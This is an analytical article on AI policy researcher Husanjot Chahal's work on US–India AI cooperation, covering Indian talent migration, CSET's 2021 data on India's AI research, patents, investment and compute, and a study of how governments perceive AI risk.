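# Husanjot Chahal on AI Talent Flows and US–India AI Cooperation

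## Chahal's career and the policy debate behind her work

Husanjot (Husan) Chahal is an AI policy researcher. In *India's Tech Talent Flows* (The Diplomat, 2021), she argues that the flow of students and skilled workers between India and the United States is "more an avenue of cooperation than competition". She sees India as a partner in AI and thinks the United States should build closer ties with it.

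She made the case mainly in 2021 and 2022, as a research analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank that studies technology and national security. Besides that essay, she contributed to a data report on India's AI capacity, a proposal for military cooperation and a report on AI in the Quad (the United States, Australia, India and Japan).

Chahal came to AI from security studies. She studied political science at the University of Delhi, then earned master's degrees in international security and terrorism at Nottingham and in security studies at Georgetown. In New Delhi she worked on South Asian security at two research institutes, including the Ministry of Defence's Institute for Defence Studies and Analyses. Her CSET profile also lists the World Bank's corporate security division and Prevalent, a cybersecurity risk firm in Washington.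 Her South Asian Voices author page, *Husanjot Chahal*, lists the military proposal and an earlier review of Narendra Modi's first four years of foreign policy. Both reflect her interests, as she mostly writes about AI in relations between states.

At CSET she also co-wrote work on measuring military advantage in data, trust between people and machines working in teams, AI methods that need little data, and South Korea's AI sector. She then joined OpenAI's geopolitics team, and in October 2023 she was working from Delhi. Her route from a Delhi college to Washington and back to Delhi with an American employer resembles the circulation she describes, though one career is not evidence for a policy. More recently she has been an AI risk analyst at the Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG), according to ORCG's *Husanjot Chahal*.

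### Talent, chips and allies in 2021

The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which the US Congress created in 2018, delivered its final report in March 2021. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, chaired the Commission, which warned that China could overtake the United States as the leading power in AI within a decade. CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, was one of the commissioners.

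Much of the debate concerned four inputs to AI: people who can design systems, research to build on, money, and compute (the computing power to train and run the systems). American strategists counted these as national assets because most of them have a location and a limited supply. A researcher works in one laboratory at a time, a dollar of investment funds one company, and a chip sits in one data centre. Published research fits this description less well because anyone can read it, so a country's advantage there depends on having people who can understand it and take it further. The inputs also substitute poorly for one another. Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted in its work on US–India cooperation that capital can pay for foundational breakthroughs, but building and maintaining the systems behind them takes specialists.

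The Commission therefore wrote that countries that attract and keep skilled workers "gain strategic and economic advantages over competitors", a line Chahal quotes in The Diplomat. Taken literally, this means that an engineer who leaves Bengaluru for California is a gain for the United States and a loss for India. Chahal accepts that the United States gains but doubts that India loses, because she thinks the Indian economy could not have employed many of the people who leave. The disagreement is therefore partly empirical, since it depends on what those people would have done at home.

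Anyone who wants to treat talent as a national asset has to count it, but nobody can count it directly, so researchers use proxies. One of the briefs on Chahal's CSET page uses number of publications, number of citations, and an h-index for AI to identify the most influential AI researchers in the United States between 2010 and 2021. (A researcher has an h-index of 20 if 20 of their papers have at least 20 citations each.) These are reasonable measures of academic standing, but they will miss an engineer who keeps a large training run going and publishes nothing, which is a sizeable omission for a country that exports engineers.

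Allies mattered so much partly because China has about four times the population of the United States and had a government plan to lead in AI. In addition, no single country controlled the supply of chips. Taiwan, about 110 miles from the Chinese mainland, made most of the advanced ones, using machines that came largely from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. Washington could not secure that supply chain, or deny China the use of it, without the other governments involved. Values were another reason. Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, told a summit hosted by the Commission in July 2021 that condemning "techno-authoritarianism" in China and Russia was not enough, and that democracies had to pass the technological test together.

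In the same speech, Blinken also said that "we must preserve our competitive and comparative advantages" and described investment in chip factories on American soil as an important part of that (Taipei Times, 2021). Preserving American advantages conflicts a little with partnership, because a partner such as India would also like the factories.

The Biden administration's new National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Office nonetheless made work with allies and partners a priority, and Chahal opens her essay with that fact. India is one of the partners. It has no defence treaty with the United States and has long avoided formal alliances, so including it took more argument than including Japan or Britain.

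The Commission had supplied some of that argument. It proposed a US–India Strategic Tech Alliance, which would have made India a focal point of American technology strategy in the Indo-Pacific. India is a democracy with a population on China's scale and a very large supply of engineers. It also had its own reasons to worry about Beijing, including a deadly clash between Indian and Chinese soldiers on their disputed border in June 2020. Chahal's essay puts more weight on democratic values and on India's commitment to responsible technology, but the shared worry about China was probably a stronger basis for cooperation. Looking back in April 2025, Tarun Chhabra, who coordinated technology and national security policy in Biden's White House, spoke of weak points in supply chains, China, and "opportunities in talent flow and cooperation", according to ThePrint's *Tarun Chabra, former US coordinator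 for Technology backs India-US alignment*.

After the Commission ended, Schmidt founded a successor organisation, the Special Competitive Studies Project. Its *U.S. India AI and Emerging Technology Compact* (2026) again recommends that the two governments coordinate on AI applications, infrastructure, talent and policy. It is more explicit than Chahal's essay about what each country would give and receive. India would contribute technical graduates, data, a growing market and experience of running digital services for a whole population. In return, it would get faster access to secure compute and advanced research.

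In 2021 the two countries already had two channels for such work, and Chahal returns to both in her writing. The Quad is a semi-formal grouping, with summits and working groups but no treaty. CSET describes its four members as committed to an open, accessible and secure technology ecosystem and to a democratic alternative to China's model. The Indo-US Science and Technology Forum, which both governments support, launched the narrower US–India Artificial Intelligence initiative (USIAI) in 2021 as a forum for joint research. Chahal saw it as a place where researchers from the two countries could meet. She added that money, visas and controls on sharing data and materials would still be obstacles, and a forum can do little about them.

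### How seven governments saw AI risk

A partnership on "responsible" AI assumes that the partners worry about roughly the same things. In her 2021 essay, Chahal assumed that India was committed to responsible development, and at OpenAI she worked on a study that could have tested that assumption.

She described the project to Audrey Tang, then Taiwan's digital minister, in a long conversation that Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs published as *Interview with OpenAI Researcher Husan Chahal*. The transcript is undated, but they must have spoken in the last days of October 2023. Tang mentions OpenAI's new work on "preparedness", including a challenge for ideas about preventing catastrophic misuse, which the company announced in *Frontier risk and preparedness* on 26 October. Both speakers treat the AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in England, which opened on 1 November, as still to come.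 The ministry's list of Tang's later meetings, *Background Information*, begins on 3 November and does not include the conversation, which is consistent with an October date.

The study examined where governments agreed and disagreed about the nature, degree and urgency of AI risks. It covered the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, India and the Netherlands. Chahal's team chose them because each had a current or potential part in the semiconductor supply chain, which she called "just a scoping mechanism". Taiwan and the Netherlands are obvious choices by that criterion, but India made very few chips in 2023. It must have qualified largely because of its potential and its engineers, who designed many chips.

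Tang took the selection rule more seriously than Chahal did. Taiwan had recently come through a severe drought, and Tang said that worse management of its irrigation would have cut off the water to TSMC, the island's dominant chipmaker, and might have delayed AI development by two years or more. This is a minister's estimate of their own country's importance, but a government on this list could still slow AI down by accident, whatever its officials thought about the risks.

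The researchers first planned to work from national strategies, regulatory frameworks and ethical guidelines. For Taiwan, they read a 2019 AI action plan and a later report on the country's readiness for AI. It seemed to Chahal that these mentioned the problems of biased algorithms and a lack of transparency without much detail, and left regulation mostly to existing laws on personal data and cybersecurity. Other governments had written much more or much less. Chahal told Tang that the team would have had to make several assumptions to compare them, presumably about why a strategy leaves out a particular risk. Its drafters may have dismissed the risk, never considered it, or left it to another ministry.

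So the team added a questionnaire, asking people in each country the same questions and aiming to place their answers on a spectrum. Most of the people they asked were government officials, and some were academics or members of civil society with real influence on policy.

Chahal said that only one of the seven governments, Britain's, had officially discussed long-term existential risk in its policy documents. This is the possibility that AI could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. By her reading, therefore, the published strategies of India and the United States did not address it.

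Tang replied that officials in Taiwan's digital ministry talked explicitly about the probability of doom, extinction and limits on chips, and the ministry published transcripts of such conversations. Tang had also signed the 2023 statement by AI researchers and executives that listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. A count of policy papers would have classed Taiwan's government as silent on the subject, even though one of its ministers was discussing it almost daily.

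Interviews can also mislead, because with a handful of officials per country, the choice of whom to ask might matter as much as the wording of the questions. Tang, a programmer who had worked for years on Apple's Siri, joked about being a "weird" policymaker. One respondent like Tang could make a whole government look more worried than it is.

The wording also caused problems. One item stated that AI is a tool and that the biggest risk from generative AI lies in how people choose to use it. Tang strongly disagreed with the first half and strongly agreed with the second, so no single answer could have captured both views. Tang objected to the word "is", arguing that AI ought to be a tool but that the algorithms that rank social media posts had stopped being one once they began to shape users' behaviour. Artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people across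 most intellectual tasks, raised a similar problem. Chahal noted that officials defined it in very different ways, so an official who expects AGI in thirty years may have the same systems in mind as one who thinks it has arrived. Tang thought that GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, already qualified.

Chahal said little about India in particular. Her one concrete observation was that the Indian government tends to name outside organisations, called "knowledge partners", that help with each report it publishes, whereas American agencies consult outsiders at some stages of making policy. This difference matters for a study of this kind because the views in an Indian strategy paper may partly be the partner's.

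Chahal did the work because people in Washington and Silicon Valley discussed AI risk in "vastly different" ways, she told Tang. Future efforts to govern AI would need countries to cooperate, she said, which is hard if "everyone's speaking a different language". Tang hoped for something more definite, a shared first safety milestone that governments could budget towards. Tang also worried that agreements among those who already hold power tend to entrench it. Chahal did not take a side on that. She described her task as translating between conversations and putting them in context. She said she personally preferred to keep "AI safety" as a broad heading, with misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend) as a big part of it because of its potential for catastrophe.

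She expected initial findings by December 2023, too late for the Bletchley Park summit. She also warned that the results might never be published, because the work involved coordinating with officials in several countries and was subject to some confidentiality clauses. In that case, according to the copy of her remarks at archive.tw, the team would share the study with those who had helped, within OpenAI, and with other researchers case by case. No public version seems to have appeared since. The remark about Britain is therefore a researcher's spoken summary of work in progress, and nobody outside those groups can check how the team read the Indian documents or what Indian officials told it.

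There is even less public information about her work at ORCG, which does not seem to have published anything under her name. JorgeTorresC, Ulloa and colleagues (2023), in *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales (ORCG) Recap 2023*, describe the organisation as a scientific diplomacy group that emerged in February 2023 to propose ways of managing global risks in Spanish-speaking countries. Its work extends well beyond AI, and *2024 a year of consolidation for ORCG* reports a project to map biosafety and biosecurity needs across Latin America. The ORCG project close to her subject is AI Risk Explorer, a website of curated information on AI risk scenarios. Open Philanthropy's *Observatorio de Riesgos Catastróficos Globales AI Risk Explorer* records a recommended grant of $212,510 over two years for the website. It is unclear whether she has worked on it.

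## The 2021 report on India's AI capacity

The argument that India is a valuable AI partner depends partly on how much AI capacity India has, and at the start of 2021 nobody had put together a full assessment. Chahal, Abdulla and two colleagues, Jonathan Murdick and Ilya Rahkovsky, tried to supply one in *Mapping India's AI Potential*, a data brief that CSET published in March 2021. They describe India as having a great many engineers and research papers, a modest number of patents, small but growing investment, and too little computing power.

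### Five measures and a missing sixth

The authors chose five inputs to AI and found something countable for each:

- Talent: graduates in engineering and computer science, from government education statistics in India, China and the United States.
- Research: AI papers from 2010 to 2019, from five merged databases holding 109.8 million papers. The authors estimate that these cover over 90% of the world's scholarly output.
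- Patents: AI patent families from 2002 to 2019. A family is every patent document about the same invention, so an application filed in four countries counts once.
- Companies and investment: equity investment in privately held AI companies from 2015 to 2019, from Crunchbase, a commercial database of start-ups.
- Cloud computing: spending on computing services that customers rent over the internet, from NASSCOM (the Indian software industry's trade association) and Gartner, a market research firm.

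The 2021 report deliberately leaves data out of its measures of India's AI capacity, though many people would include it. The data an AI system needs depends on its task, so broad proxies such as population or the amount of digital activity could mislead. A billion payment records, for example, would not help a system diagnose crop disease. This reasoning seems right, and India's more recent statistics have the same problem. AIKosh, the government's platform for sharing AI resources, held 7,541 datasets in February 2026, according to the government's Press Information Bureau, but that figure does not show whether the datasets are large, clean or useful.

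The authors acknowledge several limits in the measures they kept. Degree categories differ between countries. Some Indian research never reaches a journal, and the quality of what does is hard to judge. Companies may keep inventions as trade secrets instead of patenting them. The investment figures exclude publicly traded companies and internal AI spending by firms outside the AI sector. The authors have least confidence in the computing figures, which come mainly from third parties.

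For India, the gap in the investment data is probably the most serious of these, because its big technology firms are publicly traded. The investment total leaves out whatever the Tata group's listed companies spend on AI from their own revenue. Yet in the same brief, Tata Sons is the top holder of Indian AI patents, and Tata Consultancy Services' research labs and Harvard are one of the most productive Indian–American research pairs.

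Another limit is that CSET assigns papers to countries by the address of the author's institution, so a paper by an Indian researcher at a Californian university adds to the American count. The brief therefore measures AI capacity located in India and leaves out the large amount of AI work that Indians do abroad.

### Many papers, fewer citations

CSET's data contain 84,384 AI papers from 2010 to 2019 with at least one author at an Indian institution. That was a little over 4% of the world's AI papers and put India fourth, just behind the United Kingdom and ahead of Germany and Japan. Chahal and colleagues find this impressive because India spent only $49 billion on research and development in 2015, while Germany spent $132 billion and Japan $170 billion in 2017. They note in an endnote that India ranked third in the world for scientific papers in all fields. Its rank in AI was therefore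 roughly in line with its rank in science overall.

Pattern recognition made up 23% of Indian AI papers and computer vision 15%. Speech recognition stands out more, at 5% compared with 2% worldwide. The report suggests that India's many languages give researchers more to work on.

India fell to 15th when countries were ranked by citations. If the ranking uses total citations, as it seems to, at least eleven countries wrote fewer AI papers than India but received more citations. The report lists 18,188,313 citations to Indian AI papers, or about 216 per paper. That average is implausibly high for a collection of this size, so the total probably counts something else or contains an error. The ranking could still be right if the same error affected every country, but it deserves less trust than the count of papers.

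Only 16% of the Indian papers had a foreign co-author, the lowest share among the ten countries that produced the most papers. Of the roughly 13,500 Indian papers with a foreign co-author, 5,339 (about 40%) had one in the United States, about five times the number for the next country.

These 5,339 papers came from many different institutions. Carnegie Mellon University and the Indian Institutes of Technology wrote the most together, but only 74, even with all 23 institutes counted as one. The authors suggest that established institutional partnerships, such as the Indo-US Science and Technology Forum, may explain the American lead. Personal ties between researchers seem at least as likely an explanation, since the papers were spread across so many institutions.

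The relationship was also lopsided. India was only the eighth-largest source of foreign co-authors for American AI researchers. They wrote 38,502 papers with colleagues in China, about seven times as many as with colleagues in India.

### Do foreign co-authors raise citations?

Chahal and colleagues write in their summary that Indian researchers collaborate less with foreigners "to the detriment of the quality and impact of their research", but in their conclusion they write only that this "may have implications" for quality and impact. The cautious wording is better because their evidence consists only of India's low rankings on both collaboration and citations, and a 2016 study of co-authorship and citations at young universities.

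The same pattern could have other causes. A strong researcher in Delhi is more likely to attract a co-author at Carnegie Mellon, and would have drawn more citations even without one. Funding could also explain the pattern. Indian scientists name lack of funding as one barrier to international work, and it presumably also lowers the quality of their work at home.

Some of the effect may come from how CSET counts citations. It credits a paper to every country where at least one author works. If an American team with one member working in India writes a paper that gets 1,000 citations, CSET credits India with all 1,000. A country that collaborates more will therefore rise in the citation rankings even if its own research does not improve.

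Suppose, however, that collaboration really does cause citations, and that a paper with a foreign co-author gets twice as many as one without. Taking the purely Indian paper as 1, the average Indian paper then scores:

0.84 × 1 + 0.16 × 2 = 1.16

If papers with foreign co-authors drew twice as many citations as India's other papers, doubling their share from 16% to 32% would raise India's average citations per paper by 14%. If they drew three times as many, the gain would be 24%. These multipliers are invented, and the brief gives no citation totals for other countries, but gains of this size seem unlikely to move India from 15th place to fourth. Low collaboration probably accounts for a small part of India's low citation impact.

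CSET could have used its data for a better test by comparing the citations of Indian papers with and without foreign co-authors, or by following the same researchers before and after their first foreign collaboration. Even that would not fully separate the effect of collaboration from selection, because researchers often find foreign partners just as their work is improving.

The 16% is also an average over a decade in which collaboration was growing. From 2010 to 2019, papers with American co-authors grew by 180%, papers with co-authors elsewhere by 195%, and India's own output by 39%. The report labels these figures as average yearly rates, but the formula in its endnotes gives total growth over the period. They must be totals, because the report gives 124% for machine learning, and nine years at that rate would have multiplied the number of papers about 1,400 times.

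India has since moved up by number of AI publications. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, puts India's share of the world's AI publications in 2024 at 7.55%, compared with 7.29% for the United States and 17.76% for China. India's lead over the United States is too small to rely on, because the database lists no country for 39% of the papers. The database also covers only English-language work in computer science, so the comparison with 2021 is rough.

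India's AI research still has less influence than its volume would suggest. Authors at Indian institutions contributed to 4 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2024, while Americans contributed to 46 and Chinese authors to 41.

### Patents

India ranked eighth in the world in AI patent families between 2002 and 2019, slightly above Russia and France. Chahal and colleagues call this result impressive because India had none before 2002. India ranked lower relative to its population or the size of its economy.

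India's AI patent applications rose tenfold between 2012 and 2018. AI patenting grew at roughly the same rate worldwide, according to the report, so the increase doesn't show that India was catching up with other countries.

In their summary they also call these patents "Indian-owned", but they assigned each patent family to the country where it was first filed, regardless of who owned it. The count could therefore include patents from an American company's laboratory in Bengaluru and miss those that an Indian company filed first in the United States.

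Over 70% of India's AI patent families were linked to personal devices and computing, business, telecommunications or life sciences. Transport accounted for 24% of AI patent families worldwide, largely because the category includes self-driving vehicles, but only 3% in India, or 43 patents.

By 2018, applications far outnumbered grants. Indian applicants have 48 months to request an examination, so the report predicted that many of the newer applications would later become patents. That prediction seems to have held. The report's percentages for transport and business imply between 1,400 and 1,800 Indian patent families over the whole 18 years, granted or not, while Stanford HAI counted about 530 Indian AI patents granted in 2024 alone.

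India still obtains only 0.4% of the world's AI patents, against 74% for China and 12% for the United States. India and the United States now publish similar numbers of AI papers, yet the United States obtains about thirty times as many AI patents. The explanations given in the 2021 report (weak protection of intellectual property, slow processing, and the cost of filing compared with publishing a paper) may account for some of this gap. Another likely reason is that Indian AI research comes more from universities and less from companies with products to protect.

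### How fast investment grew

Of the 51,131 Indian companies listed on Crunchbase, CSET identified 361 as privately held AI companies. Between 2015 and 2019, American investors took part in seven times as many deals with them as Chinese investors did, and in deals worth three to five times as much.

This method credits the full value of a funding round to every nationality that took part, so a small Chinese stake in a large round looks like a large Chinese investment. Chahal and colleagues therefore also looked at rounds whose disclosed investors all came from one country. American investors alone made 68 deals worth an estimated $539 million, while Chinese investors alone made 8 worth $34 million, about a sixteenth as much. This gap strengthens the report's claim that the United States was the leading foreign investor. Indian investors alone invested more than either, with 191 deals worth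 an estimated $793 million.

The growth figures are confusing. The authors write that investment "nearly tripled" after 2018, and also that it rose by more than 400% from 2018 to 2019. Taken literally, these conflict, because a 400% rise means five times as much money. But the chart behind the 400% sets each country's 2015 investment as the baseline, so the number may be in points of that baseline. Call India's 2015 investment 100. The two claims then become:

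investment in 2019 = 3 × investment in 2018

investment in 2019 − investment in 2018 = 400

The report's claims about investment agree if it roughly doubled between 2015 and 2018 and then tripled in a single year. With 2015 set at 100, that gives 200 for 2018 and 600 for 2019. The doubling fits the "steady growth" that the report describes before 2018. The report should have given the increase from 2018 to 2019 as "400 percentage points".

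The slip matters because they also claim that India's percentage jump in 2019 was the highest of any country. If they read that off the same chart, they were not comparing growth rates for 2019. A country that went from 100 in 2015 to 1,000 in 2018 and 1,500 in 2019 would have gained 500 points and ranked above India, although its investment grew by only 50% that year.

The jump was also fragile. The report attributes most of it to large mergers and acquisitions, such as the conglomerate Reliance Industries' purchase of Haptik, which makes conversational AI for customer service. A news headline cited in the report calls the purchase a $100 million bet. Deals made by Indian investors alone had a total disclosed value of $293 million over the five years, so a single $100 million purchase could substantially change the total for a year. Much of the money in an acquisition may also go to the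 previous shareholders rather than to the company's engineers.

Investment has nonetheless kept growing. Private investors put $4.09 billion into Indian AI companies in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. India ranked sixth in the world by amount invested and fourth by number of newly funded companies, with 108. About a quarter of all private AI investment in India since 2013 came in that year. These figures exclude acquisitions, so they are not directly comparable with CSET's.

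American companies received $285.9 billion in 2025, seventy times as much as Indian companies. China's total was $12.4 billion, three times India's, but that figure excludes large sums from Chinese government funds.

### The shared computing facility

Chahal and colleagues considered computing power the weakest of the Indian inputs they studied. India made no AI chips, so they used spending on cloud services as a proxy. Indian businesses spent $2.5 billion on the cloud in 2018, or 2.4% of the $103.8 billion that American businesses spent. Indian spending had grown by about 40% a year since 2016, faster than anywhere except China, but it reached about $3.2 billion in 2020, below even NASSCOM's conservative forecast of $3.9 billion.

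This is a poor proxy, and the report itself calls it rough. It excludes companies' own data centres and includes ordinary business software that customers rent online, so a firm that moves its payroll to the cloud appears to add to India's AI capacity.

The report's evidence on supercomputers was more direct. India had three of the world's 500 fastest in November 2020, and the best of them ranked 62nd. That year NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, described the country's facilities as "islands of modest excellence" with a few petaflops (quadrillion calculations per second) each. A national programme had installed 40 supercomputers with a combined 68 petaflops by September 2026, according to Prokerala's *India's supercomputing capabilities expanding to support AI, weather forecasting, scientific research* (2026), but they still averaged under two petaflops each.

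Chahal and her co-authors thought that India's most practical course was to build a central, domestic cloud facility for AI that start-ups and researchers could share. They noted that Indian policy was already heading that way. NITI Aayog had proposed such a facility, called AIRAWAT, in January 2020.

India has since built a shared computing facility that does this job, though not on one central site. The government approved the IndiaAI Mission in 2024, with a budget of ₹10,372 crore (about $1.25 billion at the time). In March 2025 it opened an online portal to 18,693 shared GPUs, the chips that do most AI computing, according to NE Herald's *Ashwini Vaishnaw launches AI Compute Portal, unveils plans for 27 AI labs*. A year later a minister told parliament that the total had reached 38,231, according to Lokmat Times' *IndiaAI Mission onboards 38,231 GPUs, 190 projects approved* (2026). Start-ups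 and universities can rent them for ₹65 (less than a dollar) an hour.

Fourteen private companies run the chips in data centres across six cities, according to Construction World's *IndiaAI Mission Expands AI Tools Courses and Compute Capacity*. The government pools the chips through the portal and subsidises the price. This was probably quicker than building a national data centre, and it lets companies add newer chips as they appear, but it gives the state less control over the machines. In October 2026 the companies were likely to also offer capacity to customers abroad, according to Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026).

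The official totals can include approved GPUs that are not yet running. By June 2025, the companies had installed about 17,300 of the 34,333 approved GPUs, according to Outlook Business' *Over 17,000 GPUs successfully installed Under Govt’s IndiaAI Mission*. In February 2026, the government announced that it would add another 20,000.

Underuse may be a bigger problem than a shortage of GPUs. By August 2026 the government had approved 237 projects for subsidised computing and granted them 9.3 million GPU hours, according to ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026). Spread across the pool's 38,231 GPUs, that is about ten days of continuous work for each. The figure may leave out time given separately to the 20 teams the government has chosen to build Indian foundation models (large models that others can adapt to many tasks). If it is close to complete,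 most of the pool's capacity has gone to other customers or stood idle.

The pool is also small by world standards. Stanford HAI estimated that global AI computing capacity at the end of 2025 was equivalent to 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip. Even if all of the Mission's GPUs were as good as H100s, they would make up about 0.2% of that capacity. The pool is enough for many university groups and start-ups to train modest models, but a single leading American laboratory uses far more.

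## The argument that Indian migration helps both countries

In the 2021 report, India's main strength is its supply of engineers, but many of the best ones leave. Three months later, Chahal argued in her essay for The Diplomat that their departure can benefit India as well as the United States.

### From surplus graduates to a shared diaspora

Her argument starts from a mismatch between degrees and jobs. Indian institutions awarded 894,437 bachelor's degrees in engineering in 2016–17, nearly seven times as many as American ones. The Indian economy did not create enough suitable jobs for these graduates, and few of them could train further at home. Chahal and colleagues counted 31 master's graduates in engineering for every PhD in India, compared with about six in the United States. Only 2.5% of Indian higher education institutions ran doctoral programmes. The researchers attribute this partly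 to too few research centres, little financial support for students and a shortage of qualified teachers.

Students who want an advanced degree therefore often go abroad. The United States is their favourite destination and hosted 36% of all Indians studying overseas in 2016. Over 90% of Indian graduate students there intend to stay after finishing their degrees.

The American gain is easier to document. Indians received 71.7% of approved H-1B visas (temporary work visas for skilled employees), according to US government figures for 2019. First-generation immigrants from India made up 11% of the founders of the top 50 American AI start-ups, the largest share of any immigrant group. Both figures are weak measures of AI talent, though, because H-1B visas also go to doctors and architects, and 11% would be only 11 to 17 people if the start-ups had two or three founders each.

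In return, India gains remittances, investment and knowledge. Chahal presents this mainly as the Indian government's view. The 2021 report quotes a quip attributed to Abid Hussain, a former ambassador to Washington, that a brain drain is better than a "brain in the drain". China and South Korea had set up programmes to bring skilled emigrants home, while India had done little or nothing similar.

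Chahal and her co-authors add that emigrants can start joint research, set up Indian subsidiaries of foreign companies, and encourage younger people to study technical subjects. This encouragement could even leave India with more engineers than it would otherwise have, if enough of the people drawn into engineering stay.

The essay gives no figures for India's gains. India receives about $107 billion a year in remittances, according to Sahu, Saraf and colleagues (2024) in *The Geopolitics of Indian Talent*, a collection of papers from the Indian think tank Takshashila Institution. But that total covers workers of every kind in every country, and more Indian migrants live in the United Arab Emirates than in the United States, so the share from AI specialists in California must be small.

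The Indian government's opinion is also weak evidence that India gains on balance. S. Jaishankar, India's foreign minister, called support for Indian talent in the United States "a win-win for both countries" in 2020, and Chahal uses the same phrase. A minister who wants easier visas for Indian citizens would probably say this even if India were losing out overall.

Chahal concludes that the diaspora is an underused asset for both countries, and she proposes reforms for each. She recommends that the United States issue more employment-based green cards (permits for permanent residence) and create a visa for entrepreneurs or for people in emerging technologies. She says India should improve its regulation and enforce contracts more reliably for overseas Indians who want to work there. She wants the two governments to settle their differences over data privacy and storage through diplomacy.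 She also calls for more joint research between scientists in India and the diaspora, partly because Indian researchers rarely co-author papers with foreigners.

She also suggests that India encourage American universities to open campuses there. This would address worries about a brain drain better than green cards would, because some students could get an American education without leaving India. More green cards would probably push stay rates even higher.

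### How many Indian PhDs are earned abroad?

Chahal and colleagues' figures for engineering do not support their conclusion that India produces very few doctoral students, "with most of them going overseas, especially to the United States". Between 2015 and 2017, Indian universities awarded an average of 3,686 engineering doctorates a year, while Indians earned an average of 783 at American universities.

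The report gives the first number as 21% of the second. This is easy to misread as the share of Indian PhDs earned in the United States, but the 783 are not part of the 3,686. The American share of the two groups together is:

783 ÷ (783 + 3,686) = 17.5%

This leaves out Canada and every other destination. For most Indian engineering PhDs to be earned abroad, universities in those other countries would have had to award Indians more than 2,903 a year, nearly four times the American number, which seems unlikely. The United States had 36% of all Indian students abroad. If it also had 36% of those earning engineering doctorates, the total earned abroad would be about 2,175 a year, or 37% of all Indian engineering PhDs.

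The claim may have been meant to apply to computer science, much of which Indian statistics count separately from engineering, or only to the strongest students. As written, it exaggerates India's dependence on foreign universities. The number of engineering PhDs from Indian universities was also rising quickly, from 2,785 in 2015 to 4,907 in 2017.

If 90% of the 783 stayed in the United States, the brain drain was about 705 engineering PhDs a year, equal to 19% of the number India trained itself. If they had all returned, India would still have had about 26 master's graduates for every PhD, instead of 31. So the shortage of PhDs comes mostly from how few Indian engineers take a doctorate anywhere, and emigration to the United States explains a fairly small part of it. Some of the 705 might never have earned a doctorate if they had stayed in India.

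### Where the strongest researchers work

India's losses look much worse among the best researchers than in a count of all PhDs. *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle*, a paper for Carnegie India (Suri 2025), cites data from the think tank MacroPolo on where leading AI researchers from India work. In 2019 nearly all of them were abroad. By 2022 almost 20% had chosen to stay in India, but most still left.

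Chahal later studied the American end of this flow in *Voices of Innovation*, a 2023 CSET brief she wrote with Sara Abdulla. To identify influential researchers, they took the top 100 by publications, by citations and by h-index, which gave 217 people after removing duplicates. They searched CVs, LinkedIn profiles, biographies and other public sources to find out where each person came from and where they worked in September 2022.

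At least 152 of the 217 (70%) were born or educated abroad. Fifty of them came from China, 14 from India, 10 from the United Kingdom and 9 from Taiwan. India's share was 6.5% of the whole group, or 9% of those with a foreign background. These origins are estimates, often inferred from where someone had studied.

India's share of these researchers is far below its share of H-1B visas, partly because the visas mostly go to people who will never try to publish much. Another reason is that most of the researchers with foreign backgrounds were over 45 and had probably arrived before 2010. The number of Indians studying mathematics, computer science or engineering in the United States doubled in the decade after 2009, but few of those students could have reached the top 100 by 2021. A list made today might include more Indians.

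The brief supports Chahal's claim that the United States gains from immigration, since 87% of the researchers with foreign backgrounds still had an American affiliation in 2022. It also gives some support to her idea of the diaspora as a bridge, because about 40% of these researchers collaborated most often with people in their country of origin. But 14 people can produce only a limited amount of joint research, and CSET does not list India among the group's most common partner countries.

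### The brain-drain objection

High stay rates could leave India without the researchers it needs to build its own AI industry. The 2021 report lists a lack of people working on cutting-edge algorithms among India's weaknesses, and its authors expect more PhDs to bring better research, more inventions and more investment. The damage can also build up over time, because an emigrant who would have become a professor in Chennai would have trained other researchers. A shortage of qualified teachers is one reason India awards so few PhDs.

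Chahal replies that India cannot yet absorb these people. She writes that building the necessary universities and laboratories would take resources that the government could not spare in 2021. Until they are built, she thinks it would be expensive and unrealistic to try to keep highly skilled AI workers "in a domestic market where supply far outpaces demand".

This is a good reply for engineers with bachelor's degrees, whom India produces by the hundred thousand. It is much weaker for researchers, because India seems to have had too many programmers and too few people who could design a new model. But Chahal is right that a researcher who returned in 2021 would have found little compute or funding. India lost something when such researchers left, but probably less than their later success in America suggests.

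Suri is more worried than Chahal about India losing its top researchers. India's AI workforce is mostly project managers and people who apply existing systems, with a growing number of developers and very few leading researchers. Suri wants India to correct the loss of promising researchers "immediately", and criticises the government for planning more AI courses without asking why the best people leave. Suri proposes four to six well-funded centres of excellence that would pay globally competitive salaries and bring some researchers back from the United States and Europe.

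Suri also thinks India should keep exporting talent, so Suri and Chahal disagree less than they seem to. Chahal sees building research capacity in India as a long-term project and would draw on the diaspora in the meantime, while Suri would start competing for a small number of people now. That seems feasible on a modest scale. Paying 100 researchers $200,000 each would cost $20 million a year, about 8% of the IndiaAI Mission's average annual budget. Leading American laboratories could easily offer more, so India would have to rely partly on people who wanted to come home anyway.

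India can also absorb more researchers than it could in 2021, now that the government subsidises GPUs and backs teams building foundation models. If much of the shared computing pool really is idle, a lack of chips can no longer be the main thing keeping researchers away, and India may instead lack people who can use them well.

Another doubt is whether the diaspora has enough political influence to help get Chahal's reforms through Congress. Indian American groups lobbied for the US–India civil nuclear agreement, and people often cite the deal as proof of their power. One of the papers collected by Sahu and colleagues argues that their role may have been exaggerated, because Indian Americans faced a strong non-proliferation lobby, had few representatives in senior positions, and made up too small a share of the electorate to decide the matter. A second paper in the collection gives a more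 hopeful view of emigrants as a source of expertise for Indian technology projects, a role that would not depend on influence in Washington.

### Visas and student numbers since 2025

American policy has mostly moved in the opposite direction from Chahal's recommendations. On 19 September 2025, President Trump signed a proclamation requiring a $100,000 payment with each new H-1B petition, according to the White House's *H-1B FAQ* (2025). Fees had previously been between $2,000 and $5,000 in typical cases, according to L'Orient Today's *Trump administration moves to impose more than $100,000 fee*.

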